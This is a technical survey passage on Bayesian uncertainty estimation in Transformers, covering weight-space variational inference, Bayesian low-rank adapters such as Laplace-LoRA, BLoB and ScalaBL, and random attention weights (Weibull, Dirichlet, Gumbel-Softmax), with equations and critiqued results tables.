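Mean-field variational inference gives every entry of the projection matrices its own independent Gaussian. Each entry then has a mean and a standard deviation, which doubles the number of parameters. *The Bayesian Transformer*, a master's thesis (Cinquin, 2021), describes this method. The means start at ordinary random values and the standard deviations start near 0.0009, so the network is almost deterministic at first, which made training more stable.

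The network does not have to draw each weight separately. If a token vector has components $x_k$, and the entries of the query matrix have means $\mu_{kj}$ and standard deviations $\sigma_{kj}$, then component $j$ of the query is itself Gaussian:

$$q_j\sim\mathcal N\Big(\sum_k x_k\mu_{kj},\ \sum_k x_k^2\sigma_{kj}^2\Big).$$

Sampling the query directly gives less noisy gradients than sampling the projection matrix. Each token then gets its own noise, as if a separate matrix had been sampled for it.

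The KL term has the same form as for a standard normal prior, but with $\mu$ and $\sigma$ divided by $s$, the prior's standard deviation. A small $s$ keeps the means close to zero, while a large $s$ heavily penalizes giving any weight a precise value.

### Early models

In *Bayesian Layers*, Tran, Dusenberry and colleagues (2018) presented a software library with Bayesian replacements for ordinary network layers. To demonstrate it, they put priors on the projection matrices and feed-forward layers of an English-to-French translation model with 2.8 billion parameters. The added standard deviations brought the model to more than five billion parameters, and they trained it on up to 512 processor cores. They write that it predicted text as well as the best models of the time and had a higher predictive variance. The experiment showed that such a model could be trained at this size, but they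 give no figures for the variance, so it did not show that the model's uncertainty was useful.

Xue and colleagues applied variational inference to selected layers of language models for speech recognition. Cinquin objects that their prior was not strictly Bayesian, because they set its means to weights already learned through ordinary training.

Sankararaman, Wang and Fang (2022), in *BayesFormer*, used a simpler distribution that needs no standard deviation for each weight. In their variational family, row $i$ of a matrix follows

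$$w_i\sim p\,\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)+(1-p)\,\mathcal N(m_i,\sigma^2 I),$$

where $m_i$ is a learned row and $p$ a fixed probability. When $\sigma$ is tiny, each draw either deletes the row or leaves it at its learned value. Deleting row $i$ of the query matrix has the same effect as setting component $i$ of its input to zero, which is dropout. The KL term becomes, approximately, a penalty on the squared size of the learned weights.

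BayesFormer's derivation treats the query, key and value matrices as separate random quantities, so the model applies a separate dropout mask to the input of each, with new masks for every head and layer. It also removes the usual dropout inside attention.

Sankararaman and colleagues pretrained this model and a standard one on the same 16 gigabytes of text. Across eight language tasks, this model scored 85.0 on average and the standard one 84.6. The gains were larger with a smaller pretraining corpus, where the score on CoLA, the sentence-acceptability task, rose from 21.3 to 32.1. In translation, the gain was 0.3 points in BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations.

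These results measure accuracy. The researchers used the uncertainty estimates only in an active learning experiment, in which the model chooses the examples that people should label next. They fine-tuned on a tenth of CoLA, ranked the remaining sentences by mutual information over eleven passes, and added the top-ranked ones. With few labels, BayesFormer scored more than four points higher than a standard Transformer with Monte Carlo dropout. This is indirect evidence about the uncertainty estimates, because the score measures the resulting classifier rather than the estimates themselves. None of the experiments measured calibration or out-of-distribution detection.

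### The experiments of Cinquin and colleagues

Cinquin and colleagues tested weight distributions more systematically, on small Transformers trained from scratch. For handwritten digit classification, they trained an image Transformer on 48,000 MNIST images, with two attention blocks, one head per block and vectors of length 32. For part-of-speech tagging, which labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, they trained a Transformer with a single attention block on about 205,000 words. They also used two synthetic time series whose true variance is known.

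The table combines their results with those in Cinquin's thesis on the same models. The Fashion-MNIST column shows how well predictive entropy separated digits from pictures of clothing. The last column shows how well it separated sentences with ambiguous tags from clear ones. In "the big green fire truck", for example, "fire" could count as a noun or an adjective.

| Method | MNIST accuracy | MNIST ECE | Fashion-MNIST AUROC | Tagging accuracy | Ambiguity AUROC |
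|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic model | 0.979 | 0.022 | 0.898 | 0.971 | 0.622 |
| Ensemble of 30 | 0.983 | 0.033 | 0.923 | 0.971 | 0.621 |
| Gaussian variational inference, all weights | 0.101 | 0.097 | 0.505 | 0.871 | 0.816 |
| The same, first attention layer only | 0.959 | 0.041 | 0.825 | 0.959 | 0.591 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.972 | 0.035 | 0.834 | 0.959 | 0.718 |
| Concrete dropout | 0.981 | 0.020 | 0.835 | 0.964 | 0.591 |

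With Gaussians on all its weights, the digit classifier did no better than chance. Its mean log-likelihood was −3.18, compared with −0.07 for the deterministic model and −2.30 for giving all ten digits equal probability. Its ECE was only 0.097 because its confidence was also low. On the harder of the two time series, the mean squared error rose from 1.17 to 2.95. Cinquin and colleagues also tried Laplace, logistic, Cauchy and Student's t distributions in place of the Gaussian, but accuracy on MNIST stayed at about 0.10 with each.

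The model also failed at out-of-distribution detection, where its AUROC of 0.505 was about chance level. However, it did best of all on ambiguous tags, with an AUROC of 0.816. That test concerns aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the sentence itself, and it used a corpus written by hand for the purpose. The advantage also disappeared when only the attention layer was random. The result is therefore weak support for a method meant to measure epistemic uncertainty.

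The Laplace approximation did much better than variational inference but worse than the deterministic model on accuracy and calibration in both classification tasks. Concrete dropout, which learns its dropout rates during training, was the strongest Bayesian method in this group. On MNIST it slightly improved both accuracy and calibration, but its AUROC for detecting clothing images as out-of-distribution was 0.835, below the deterministic model's 0.898. No weight-space method in the table beat the deterministic model at this detection task.

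To find out whether the prior was the problem, Cinquin and colleagues trained 900 deterministic Transformers from different random initializations and examined the trained weights. In most layers, the weights had a single-peaked distribution. Gaussians fitted the weights of the digit and tagging models well, but the weights of the time-series models had heavier tails. The weights showed little correlation, though nearby entries of the attention matrices were slightly correlated.

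They then chose priors to match these distributions and repeated variational inference. The likelihood improved in almost every case. For the Gaussian posterior on MNIST, the improvement was 27%, which raises the log-likelihood from −3.18 to about −2.3, roughly the score of a model that gives every digit the same probability. In the thesis, the same posterior's AUROC on clothing was almost unchanged under the new priors. These priors also depended on the data, since they came from networks trained on the same tasks.

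### Why variational inference failed

Cinquin and colleagues suspected that priors over weights imply poor priors over functions. To test this, they drew weights from the prior and, without any training, measured the entropy of the network's predictions on MNIST. With the standard priors, the entropy ranged from about 1 to about 2.3 nats, the maximum for ten classes. When the entropy is 1, the network's predictions already favour certain digits before it has seen any data. The improved priors gave entropies close to 2.3 throughout.

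So the prior was part of the problem, but repairing it did not fix the model. The entropy test is also easy to pass, because a prior that shrinks every logit towards zero gives nearly equal probabilities for every input, even if the functions it favours are not sensible.

A second possible cause is that mean-field posteriors tend to underfit. With a standard normal prior, a weight with a standard deviation of 0.01 adds about 4.1 nats to the KL term, even if its mean is zero. On 48,000 images, going from equal probabilities to perfect predictions raises the log-likelihood by at most 48,000 × 2.30, or about 110,000 nats. That would offset the KL term for about 27,000 such weights, and a larger network would have to leave its other weights noisy.

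Independence makes the noise more harmful. Suppose the data determine the sum of two weights but not their difference. Under the true posterior, both weights can vary widely as long as their sum stays nearly the same. Independent Gaussians can't represent this correlation, so either both weights must be nearly fixed or their sum becomes noisy.

The experiments did not isolate the effect of treating the weights as independent, because all five posterior distributions did so. Cinquin's Laplace approximation for the whole network also ignored correlations between weights, yet it kept 97.2% accuracy on MNIST. It takes its means from ordinary training and simplifies the network to a linear function of its weights when predicting. Its accuracy suggests that the variational objective did more harm than the independence assumption alone.

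Attention could add a third difficulty because it multiplies random quantities together. If one component of a query has mean $m_q$ and variance $v_q$, and the matching component of a key has mean $m_k$ and variance $v_k$, their product has variance

$$m_q^2v_k+m_k^2v_q+v_qv_k.$$

If all four values are 1, the variance is 3. For 64-dimensional vectors, the scaled attention score has a standard deviation of about 1.7. The softmax exponentiates the score, so an increase of one standard deviation multiplies a token's share relative to the others by 5.6. If only the query were random, the factor would be 2.7. Later layers receive the result as input and add their own noise.

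The arithmetic behind this mechanism is correct, but the results in the table are evidence against it as the main cause. The tagging model has only one attention layer. Making that layer random lowered accuracy from 0.971 to 0.959, while making the whole network random lowered it to 0.871, so most of the loss required noise outside attention. Cinquin and colleagues did not compare making the queries and keys random with making only the values random, which would have tested the multiplication directly. They instead moved the distribution to the attention weights, where variational inference kept accuracy close to that of the deterministic model.

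### Low-rank adapters for pretrained models

*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (Yang, Robeyns et al., 2023) argues that Bayesian methods have more to offer in fine-tuning than in pretraining. Large models are fairly well calibrated after pretraining because it uses so much data, but fine-tuning often uses a few thousand examples and leaves them overconfident.

Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, a benchmark built on the Qwen3 models, show how far this can go:

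| Dataset | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Accuracy after | NLL before | NLL after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 0.912 | 0.918 | 0.947 | 0.833 |
| Winogrande, small (common sense) | 0.511 | 0.760 | 1.656 | 2.614 |
| SLAKE (questions on medical scans) | 0.789 | 0.892 | 0.778 | 0.980 |
| MathVerse (mathematics with diagrams) | 0.502 | 0.513 | 1.749 | 4.757 |

On Winogrande, fine-tuning made the model far more accurate but made its probabilities far worse. The fine-tuned model was right 76% of the time, yet its NLL was 2.61. Giving each of the two possible answers a probability of one half would yield an NLL of only 0.69, so the model must have given many of the right answers a probability near zero.

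The fine-tuning method in all these experiments is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It leaves a pretrained matrix $W_0$ fixed and learns a change to it as the product of two thin matrices:

$$W=W_0+BA,\qquad A\in\mathbb R^{r\times d_{\text{in}}},\quad B\in\mathbb R^{d_{\text{out}}\times r}.$$

This leaves $r(d_{\text{in}}+d_{\text{out}})$ parameters to learn (*Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, 2026). With $r=8$, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix needs 65,536 instead of 16.8 million. In Yang and colleagues' experiments on LLaMA2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, the adapters on the query and value matrices and the output layer had about six million parameters in total.

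The adapter also makes the prior easier to choose. When $BA$ is zero, the network is exactly the pretrained model, so a zero-mean prior on the adapter encodes the assumption that the new task probably requires only a small change to a model that already works. Unlike the prior in Xue and colleagues' speech models, this prior does not use the task's training data twice.

### Laplace-LoRA step by step

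Laplace-LoRA, by Yang and colleagues, extends the Laplace approximation from the last layer to all the adapters. The Gaussian's mean is the adapter weights that ordinary fine-tuning produces.

The covariance of the Gaussian comes from the curvature of the training objective:

$$\Sigma=(F+\lambda I)^{-1}.$$

Here $F$ is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the model's probabilities change along each direction in parameter space, and $\lambda$ is the precision of the prior. If $\lambda=1$, a direction with $F=99$ gets a variance of 0.01, while a direction with no information from the data keeps the prior variance of 1.

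For six million parameters, $F$ would have 36 trillion entries. Laplace-LoRA therefore treats each layer separately and writes that layer's part of $F$ as a product of two smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. One of the two is still as large as the pretrained matrix, with 4,096 rows and columns, so the method stores only a low-rank approximation of this factor.

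To predict on a new input $x_*$, the method approximates the logits as a linear function of the adapter. A Gaussian over the adapter then becomes a Gaussian over the logits, with covariance

$$\Lambda=J\,\Sigma\,J^{\top},$$

where $J$ contains the derivatives of the logits for $x_*$ with respect to the adapter's parameters. The last step draws logits from this Gaussian, applies the softmax to each draw and averages the probabilities.

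For a question with two answers and a logit gap of 4, ordinary fine-tuning gives a confidence of 0.98. If the gap has a standard deviation of 3 under the Laplace-LoRA posterior, averaging over that posterior lowers the confidence to about 0.87. A second question with the same gap but a standard deviation near zero stays at 0.98. Temperature scaling would give both questions the same confidence, so of the two methods only Laplace-LoRA can rank one below the other. Laplace-LoRA can also choose $\lambda$ from the training data, without the separate validation set that temperature scaling needs.

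Yang and colleagues tested the method on six sets of common-sense questions and on shifted data, comparing it with Monte Carlo dropout, temperature scaling and ensembles of three adapters. They report that it greatly improved the fine-tuned model's calibration. However, *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the method needs a backward pass through the network for every prediction, to calculate $J$, and that the curvature matrices take up a lot of memory.

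### Variational adapters and ensembles

BLoB, short for Bayesian low-rank adaptation by backpropagation, brings back mean-field variational inference. It puts an independent Gaussian on every entry of $A$ and leaves $B$ deterministic:

$$W=W_0+B(A_\mu+A_\sigma\odot\varepsilon),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is standard normal noise and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. Training maximises the ELBO with a standard normal prior on $A$ and an adjustable factor on the KL term. This is almost the recipe that failed on MNIST, but Samplawski and colleagues found that on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, it was about as accurate as ordinary fine-tuning.

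Several differences could explain this. If the KL term pulls $A$ all the way back to the prior, training can shrink $B$ to zero, which leaves a competent pretrained model rather than one that guesses at random. The adapters in these experiments also don't change the key matrices, so each layer adds new noise to only one side of the query-key product. No experiment here varied these features one at a time.

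Later methods mostly try to reduce the number of random quantities or the computation they require. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (ScalaBL) puts a Gaussian on a vector of length $r$ and uses $A$ and $B$ to turn each draw into a full weight matrix. With $r=8$, this takes 16 variational parameters per matrix, while BLoB needs 32,768 standard deviations for an input dimension of 4,096. Training-Free Bayesianization (TFB) adds noise to an already trained adapter, searching for the largest noise level that keeps performance on a reference dataset within a set tolerance.

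*BaLoRA* (2026) lets the noise on $A$ depend on the input, and its average output equals that of ordinary LoRA, so the mean prediction requires no extra computation. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) makes both $A$ and $B$ random and allows distributions more flexible than a Gaussian. *BaRA* (2026) chooses the rank according to the input and criticises earlier methods for fixing it in advance. *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies Laplace-LoRA's curvature approximation to a fixed model, without training an adapter.

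An ensemble of adapters needs none of this. All members share the frozen pretrained model, and each trains only its own $A$ and $B$. Ten adapters with six million parameters each add less than one percent to the storage of a seven-billion-parameter model.

### Adapters compared with ordinary fine-tuning

Samplawski and colleagues compared these approaches under the same conditions, with ten samples per prediction or ten ensemble members. Some of them also developed ScalaBL, which performed well in the comparison. On OpenBookQA, they compared BLoB and TFB with ordinary fine-tuning, using models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Temperature scaling was competitive with both methods on every uncertainty measure and needed a tenth as many forward passes. OpenBookQA is a weak test because the pretrained models already answer most of the questions correctly.

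The amount of training data made a larger difference. On the smaller versions of Winogrande, the Bayesian methods had better uncertainty scores than ordinary fine-tuning. As the training set grew, the scores of all methods converged, as expected when the posterior narrows. This limits the benefit to tasks with few examples.

To test the methods under distribution shift, Samplawski and colleagues added increasing noise to the medical images in SLAKE. Accuracy and NLL got worse for every method. At the highest noise level, ordinary fine-tuning still had low predictive entropy on the questions it got wrong, while BLoB, ScalaBL, TFB and Laplace-LoRA had much higher entropy. Temperature scaling was again competitive. The comparison covered only wrong answers, so a model with high entropy on every question would also have done well. It does not show that the Bayesian methods give wrong answers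 lower confidence than right ones.

The clearest advantage over temperature scaling came in active learning. The task was to match a plotted curve to its formula, starting from ten labelled examples and adding ten in each round. All the Bayesian methods except Laplace-LoRA reached a better NLL than the non-Bayesian ones, and ScalaBL did especially well. Samplawski and colleagues suggest that ScalaBL's small number of random parameters prevents overfitting. If so, part of the gain comes from better training rather than a better choice of examples. They attribute Laplace-LoRA's poor result to unreliable curvature estimates from so little data.

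Adapter ensembles also performed well in that experiment, but across the whole benchmark BLoB, TFB and ScalaBL often did better than ensembles and took less time to train. Samplawski and colleagues still recommend that anyone who mainly wants a calibrated classifier collect a validation set and use temperature scaling.

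## Distributions over the attention weights

A model can treat the attention weights, rather than the projection matrices, as random. Every learned matrix then stays fixed, and only the attention weights vary between runs. Methods differ in the distribution they use for a row of attention weights and in what determines that distribution's width.

### Spread-out rows and uncertain rows

An attention row of (0.5, 0.5) gives two tokens equal weight but does not indicate whether equal weights are right. A head that computes the average brightness of an image, for example, should attend equally to every patch, so an even row may be correct. A row is uncertain in the Bayesian sense only if the model assigns probability to several different rows.

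The entropy of an attention row measures how widely its weights are spread across the sequence, and rows in a deterministic Transformer have entropy too. Uncertainty about the row is how much those weights vary from one random sample to the next. Suppose two tokens have the values 1 and −1. A fixed row of (0.5, 0.5) always outputs 0. A random row that is (0.9, 0.1) half the time and (0.1, 0.9) the other half has the same average weights, but it outputs 0.8 or −0.8.

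The Dirichlet distribution, which generates rows of positive numbers that sum to one, controls the two separately. It has a mean row $A$ and a sharpness $a$, and its $j$-th weight has variance

$$\operatorname{Var}(w_j)=\frac{A_j(1-A_j)}{a+1}.$$

For a mean row of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), this gives the following standard deviations:

| Sharpness | First weight | Second weight | Third weight |
|---|---|---|---|
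| 10 | 0.138 | 0.121 | 0.090 |
| 100 | 0.046 | 0.040 | 0.030 |

A plot of the average attention weights would look the same in both cases. Even when a row spreads attention equally over three tokens, which is as spread out as it can be, a sharpness of 1,000 gives each weight a standard deviation of only 0.015.

### Gaussian noise on the scores

The simplest construction, used in the model of electricity demand, adds noise of a learned size to the attention scores. The model replaces the scaled score $\phi_{ij}$ between query $i$ and key $j$ with $\phi_{ij}+\sigma\varepsilon_{ij}$, where $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is standard normal noise, so gradients pass through as they do for a sampled projection matrix. Cinquin and colleagues used the same idea as a baseline, which they called Gaussian attention.

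The softmax depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same noise to every score in a row has no effect. If the noise is independent across scores, the logarithm of the ratio between two attention weights has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2\,\sigma$. At $\sigma=0.5$, a change of one standard deviation roughly doubles or halves the ratio.

Adding Gaussian noise after the softmax doesn't work as well, because the weights can become negative and no longer sum to one. *Bayesian Attention Modules* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports that training with a Gaussian directly on the weights easily broke down with numerical errors.

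### Weibull and lognormal weights

Fan and colleagues instead draw a random positive number $S_{ij}$ for each query-key pair, then divide each row by its sum. They choose distributions whose mean is $e^{\phi_{ij}}$, the value ordinary attention would use for $S_{ij}$. One option is the lognormal distribution, which is the distribution of the exponential of a Gaussian variable. If $\sigma$ is the same for every score, normalising the row cancels the correction that keeps the mean at $e^{\phi_{ij}}$, so lognormal attention is identical to adding Gaussian noise to the scores.

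Their other option, which performed better, is the Weibull distribution:

$$S_{ij}=\frac{e^{\phi_{ij}}}{\Gamma(1+1/k)}\,\big(-\ln(1-u_{ij})\big)^{1/k},\qquad u_{ij}\sim\text{Uniform}(0,1).$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, included to keep the mean at $e^{\phi_{ij}}$, and $k$ sets the spread. Only $u_{ij}$ is random, so gradients again pass through the formula. Earlier models with "hard" attention picked a single token at random. Ordinary gradients cannot pass through such a choice, and the usual substitute gives very noisy ones. In image captioning, Fan and colleagues' hard version scored 26.5 BLEU, compared with 32.2 for deterministic attention.

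Variational inference also needs a prior. Fan and colleagues use a gamma distribution, another distribution over positive numbers, and a small network computes its shape $\alpha_j$ from the keys. The prior does not depend on the query, so it gives a token the same importance for every query. In captioning, for example, it indicates which parts of a picture matter before the model has produced any words, and the query then adjusts their importance for each word. The prior's network is trained with the rest of the model, so the prior is learned from the data.

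The normalised weights have no convenient density, so the KL term compares the distributions of $S$ before normalisation. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Bayesian Attention Modules* (2020) points out in the published reviews that this amounts to treating the unnormalised weights as the unknown quantities. Multiplying a whole row of $S$ by ten therefore changes the KL term but not the attention weights. The advantage of using the unnormalised weights is that each layer's KL term has an exact formula, given the draws in the layers below. When Fan and colleagues estimated the term entirely by sampling, training became very unstable.

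They set $k$ by hand, so the model does not learn how uncertain to be. With $k$ fixed, the only part of the KL term that depends on a score $\phi$ is

$$\beta e^{\phi}-\alpha\phi,$$

where $\beta$ is the rate of the gamma prior. This is smallest when $e^\phi=\alpha/\beta$, the prior's mean. The KL term therefore pulls attention scores towards the prior but cannot make the distribution wider or narrower.

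Fan and colleagues often chose values of $k$ that left very little randomness. The standard deviation of $S$ is 23% of its mean at $k=5$, 12% at $k=10$ and 0.13% at $k=1000$. When they fine-tuned ALBERT, a pretrained language model, on ten language datasets, they used values of $k$ from 5 to 2000, including values of 500 or more for five of the datasets.

This matters for their main evidence about uncertainty, from answering questions about pictures. They ran the model several times per question and counted an answer as certain if the probabilities of the top two answers differed significantly in a statistical test. Their measure, PAvPU, is the share of answers that are either right and certain or wrong and uncertain. Weibull attention with the key-based prior scored 71.2, compared with 70.0 for deterministic attention.

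However, $k$ was 1,000 in this experiment, and random variation of 0.13% is unlikely to have produced the gain. Both models also used dropout to generate their samples. With the same $k$ but a fixed prior, the score was only 70.1, which suggests that the key-based prior improved training. The lognormal version also scored 70.1, with a $\sigma$ of one billionth, which is too small to change most attention scores in standard 32-bit arithmetic.

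For ordinary predictions, Fan and colleagues replace each $S_{ij}$ with its mean. This turns the model back into a deterministic Transformer at test time, so its gains in accuracy must come from training rather than from averaging over samples.

### A spread that depends on the input

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Attention Belief Networks*, keep the Weibull weights and the key-based gamma prior, but compute $k$ separately for each query and key:

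$$k_{ij}=\rho\,\ln\!\big(1+e^{f(h)_{ij}}\big)+e^{\phi_{ij}}.$$

The vector $h$ comes from the first layer's attention weights, before any randomness enters. A chain of small learned layers passes it through the network, and $f$ is another learned layer. The weight $\rho$ is set by hand. Training now adjusts the spread through the ELBO, and gradients pass through the Weibull formula as before.

The formula also makes the relative noise smaller when the score is higher, whether or not the input is familiar. If the first term contributes 1, a score of 0 gives $k=2$ and a relative standard deviation of 52%, while a score of 3 gives $k\approx21$ and about 6%.

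The first term also prevents numerical problems. Without it, a score of −3 would give $k\approx0.05$, and the normalising factor $\Gamma(1+1/k)$ would exceed $10^{18}$. This may explain why accuracy on questions about images fell from 66.9% to 44.6% when Zhang and colleagues set $\rho$ to zero. They also draw $u$ between 0.1 and 0.9 instead of between 0 and 1, because extreme values caused numerical problems. At $k=2$ this keeps every draw between 0.32 and 1.52 times the Weibull's scale parameter, but the KL formula still assumes the full Weibull distribution.

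Both Weibull methods can start from a pretrained model and need only fine-tuning. With ALBERT, a training step took 0.26 seconds for deterministic attention, 0.35 for Fan and colleagues' method and 0.41 for Zhang and colleagues' method, which also increased the number of parameters from 11.7 to 12.4 million. Zhang and colleagues report lower calibration error on shifted text, but they too replace the random weights with their means to make point predictions.

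### Dirichlet rows sampled through gamma variables

Cinquin and colleagues put a Dirichlet distribution on each row of attention weights. They compute the ordinary attention row $A_i$, then multiply it by a sharpness $a$ to get the Dirichlet's parameters. The projection matrices determine the mean row, as in a deterministic model, and $a$ is also learned during training.

With the row (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and a sharpness of 10, the parameters are 7, 2 and 1. To sample a new row, the model draws one gamma variable for each parameter and divides by their sum. Draws of 6.0, 2.5 and 0.5, for example, add up to 9 and give the row (0.67, 0.28, 0.06). Each new set of draws gives a different row, and the average of many rows approaches (0.7, 0.2, 0.1).

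Gradients are harder here because no simple formula turns parameter-free noise into a gamma variable. Cinquin and colleagues use implicit reparameterisation. Let $F(z\mid\alpha)$ be the probability that a gamma variable with parameter $\alpha$ is at most $z$. If $\alpha$ changes slightly, the sample $z$ moves so that this probability stays the same. Differentiating with that condition gives

$$\frac{dz}{d\alpha}=-\frac{\partial F(z\mid\alpha)/\partial\alpha}{q_\alpha(z)},$$

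where $q_\alpha$ is the gamma density. Training can then adjust $\alpha$ without an explicit formula for $z$.

The prior uses gamma variables with parameters proportional to the same row $A_i$. The prior and posterior therefore have the same mean row, and the KL term compares only their sharpness. Unlike the key-based prior, this prior doesn't favour particular tokens.

Earlier results gave reason to doubt that Dirichlet attention would train well. Fan and colleagues report that a translation model with Dirichlet attention weights, developed by Deng and colleagues, scored 30.1 BLEU, compared with 32.8 for deterministic attention and 33.8 for Fan and colleagues' Weibull version. They attribute the Dirichlet model's lower score to noisy gradients.

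### Results against the deterministic model

Cinquin and colleagues tested Gaussian and Dirichlet attention on the same small tasks they used to test distributions over the projection matrices. They also tried versions in which the Gaussian's variance or the Dirichlet's sharpness depends on the input. Higher log-likelihood is better. The variance error is the mean squared error of the predicted variance.

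| | Deterministic | Gaussian | Gaussian, input-dependent | Dirichlet | Dirichlet, input-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST accuracy | 0.979 | 0.979 | 0.977 | 0.974 | 0.977 |
| MNIST log-likelihood | −0.074 | −0.072 | −0.084 | −0.105 | −0.096 |
| MNIST ECE | 0.022 | 0.023 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 0.028 |
| Tagging accuracy | 0.971 | 0.969 | 0.969 | 0.968 | 0.969 |
| Tagging log-likelihood | −3.71 | −3.97 | −4.09 | −3.97 | −3.86 |
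| Tagging ECE | 0.030 | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.029 | 0.028 |
| First time series, log-likelihood | −26.2 | −26.2 | −26.2 | −22.0 | −25.2 |
| First time series, variance error | 0.014 | 0.029 | 0.045 | 0.430 | 0.101 |
| Second time series, log-likelihood | −26.6 | −26.4 | −25.3 | −24.8 | −26.3 |

Random attention kept accuracy within half a percentage point of the deterministic model's on both classification tasks, whereas Gaussian variational inference on all weights reduced the digit classifier's accuracy to chance. But random attention did not clearly improve on the deterministic model. On MNIST, Gaussian attention performed about as well as the deterministic model, and Dirichlet attention was slightly worse on all three measures. In tagging, every random version was better calibrated than the deterministic model but had a lower likelihood.

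The best result for Dirichlet attention is its likelihood on the two time series, but the result on the first series is hard to accept. The variance error of 0.430 means that the model's variance estimates were typically off by about 0.66, when the true noise variance is 0.5. The likelihood is also surprisingly high, since even the exact formula that generated the data would average only about −25.7 over a sequence of 24 steps. If the reported score of −22.0 covers all 24 steps, it should not be possible.

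Making the spread depend on the input improved the likelihood in three of eight comparisons (Gaussian attention on the second time series, and Dirichlet attention on MNIST and tagging) and worsened it in the other five. All the test sets came from the same source as their training data, so these comparisons do not show whether the spread increases on unfamiliar inputs.

### Sampled centroids

Pei, Wang and Szarvas (2021), in *Transformer Uncertainty Estimation with Hierarchical Stochastic Attention*, use noise of a fixed size. For scores $s_j$, their attention weights are

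$$w_j=\frac{\exp\big((s_j+g_j)/\tau\big)}{\sum_m\exp\big((s_m+g_m)/\tau\big)},\qquad g_j=-\ln(-\ln u_j),$$

where each $u_j$ is uniform between 0 and 1 and $\tau$ is a temperature that they set by hand. This is the Gumbel-Softmax trick. As $\tau$ approaches zero, almost all the weight goes to the token with the highest noisy score, and each token wins with exactly its ordinary softmax probability. A higher temperature gives a smoother row. The noise does not depend on the network, so gradients pass through the softmax.

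At a low temperature, this method puts nearly all of a row's weight on one randomly chosen token, even when the softmax of the scores is spread out. If that softmax is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the first token receives nearly all the weight in 70% of the runs. The head that averages brightness over all patches would put nearly all its weight on a different patch almost every time, so it would appear very uncertain even though equal weights were right for it.

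A high temperature removes most of the noise. Gumbel noise has a standard deviation of 1.28, and dividing by a temperature of 40 reduces this to 0.03. On film reviews from the same source as the training data, Pei and colleagues measured 82.6% accuracy at a temperature of 1 and 87.4% at 40, compared with 87.0% for the deterministic model.

To get more useful randomness without this loss, they added a second stage. Each key first attends to a set of vectors called centroids, which are learned along with the projection matrices. The resulting mixture of centroids replaces the key, and the query then attends to these new keys. Both stages use Gumbel-Softmax weights. Higher noise in the first stage and low noise in the second kept accuracy on familiar reviews at about 87.6%.

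The rebuilt key is always a weighted average of centroids learned from the training text, however unusual the original key was. This could make the classifier more robust to unfamiliar inputs, and Pei and colleagues report better accuracy on reviews from another source. But it could also remove the evidence that a token is unusual.

### Changing attention in a pretrained model

*UAT-LITE* does not learn a distribution at all. It applies Monte Carlo dropout to a finished classifier. Over several runs it measures how much the components of each token's embedding, the vector that enters the first layer, vary. The average standard deviation of these components is the token's uncertainty $U$. The method then changes the scores:

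$$\tilde\phi_{ij}=\phi_{ij}\,e^{-\lambda U_i}.$$

The penalty $\lambda$ is the same for all tasks. Each run uses the estimate of $U$ from earlier runs, so no separate sampling stage is necessary. The method does no training, so it uses no gradients.

In this default version, every score in a row shrinks by the same factor, which is equivalent to raising that row's softmax temperature. If the factor is 0.5, scores of 1, 0 and −1 become 0.5, 0 and −0.5, and the attention weights change from (0.67, 0.24, 0.09) to (0.51, 0.31, 0.19). An uncertain token's attention weights are therefore more spread out. The adjustment itself adds no uncertainty about the row, so any variation between runs still comes from dropout.

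Another version uses the uncertainty of the key's token, $U_j$, and aims to reduce the influence of unstable tokens, but it does so only when their scores are positive. If a stable token has a score of 0 and an unstable one has a score of −2, the unstable token receives 12% of the attention. Halving its score to −1 raises its share to 27%.

It is also doubtful that $U$ measures limited knowledge well. Dropout at a rate of 0.1 gives a component $z$ of the embedding a standard deviation of $|z|/3$, so the training data affects $U$ only through the sizes of these components. *UAT-LITE* reports almost no correlation between $U$ and the embedding's norm. On MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, it reports a rank correlation of about 0.41 between $U$ and mutual information, and this correlation was weaker on question answering.

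Its rescaling test is less encouraging. Multiplying all embeddings by a constant should not change which tokens vary most, but the rank correlation between $U$ before and after rescaling was only 0.10 to 0.23. With so few runs, much of the ranking is probably sampling noise.

### What random attention weights cannot express

Random attention weights affect the output only through differences between value vectors. Because the weights sum to one, the output can be written as

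$$o=\sum_j w_jv_j=v_1+\sum_{j\ge2}w_j\,(v_j-v_1).$$

If all the value vectors are equal, the differences are zero and the output is the same for every possible row. A sequence of one token has the same problem, since its only attention weight is always 1.

For a Dirichlet row, the size of the effect follows exactly. If each value is a single number, the output has variance

$$\operatorname{Var}(o)=\frac{1}{a+1}\Big(\sum_jA_jv_j^2-\Big(\sum_jA_jv_j\Big)^2\Big).$$

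For the attention row (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) with a sharpness of 10, the output has a standard deviation of 0.2 when the values are 1, 0 and −1, but only 0.016 when they are 1, 0.9 and 1.1. The attention weights are equally random in both cases.

The output also stays within the convex hull of the value vectors, which is the set of all their weighted averages. With two value vectors, this is the line segment between them, and with three it is usually a triangle. If every value is between 0.9 and 1.1, the output cannot be 2, even if an output of 2 is consistent with the training data. Random attention weights can therefore represent uncertainty about how to combine the values, but not about the values themselves.

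The limit is less strict in a deep network. Random attention in one layer changes the vectors that enter the next, so the next layer's value vectors and their convex hull vary between runs. The hull in the first layer is fixed, so if an unfamiliar image has nearly identical value vectors there, for example because most of its patches are blank, little randomness reaches the later layers.

### Whether the spread grows on unfamiliar inputs

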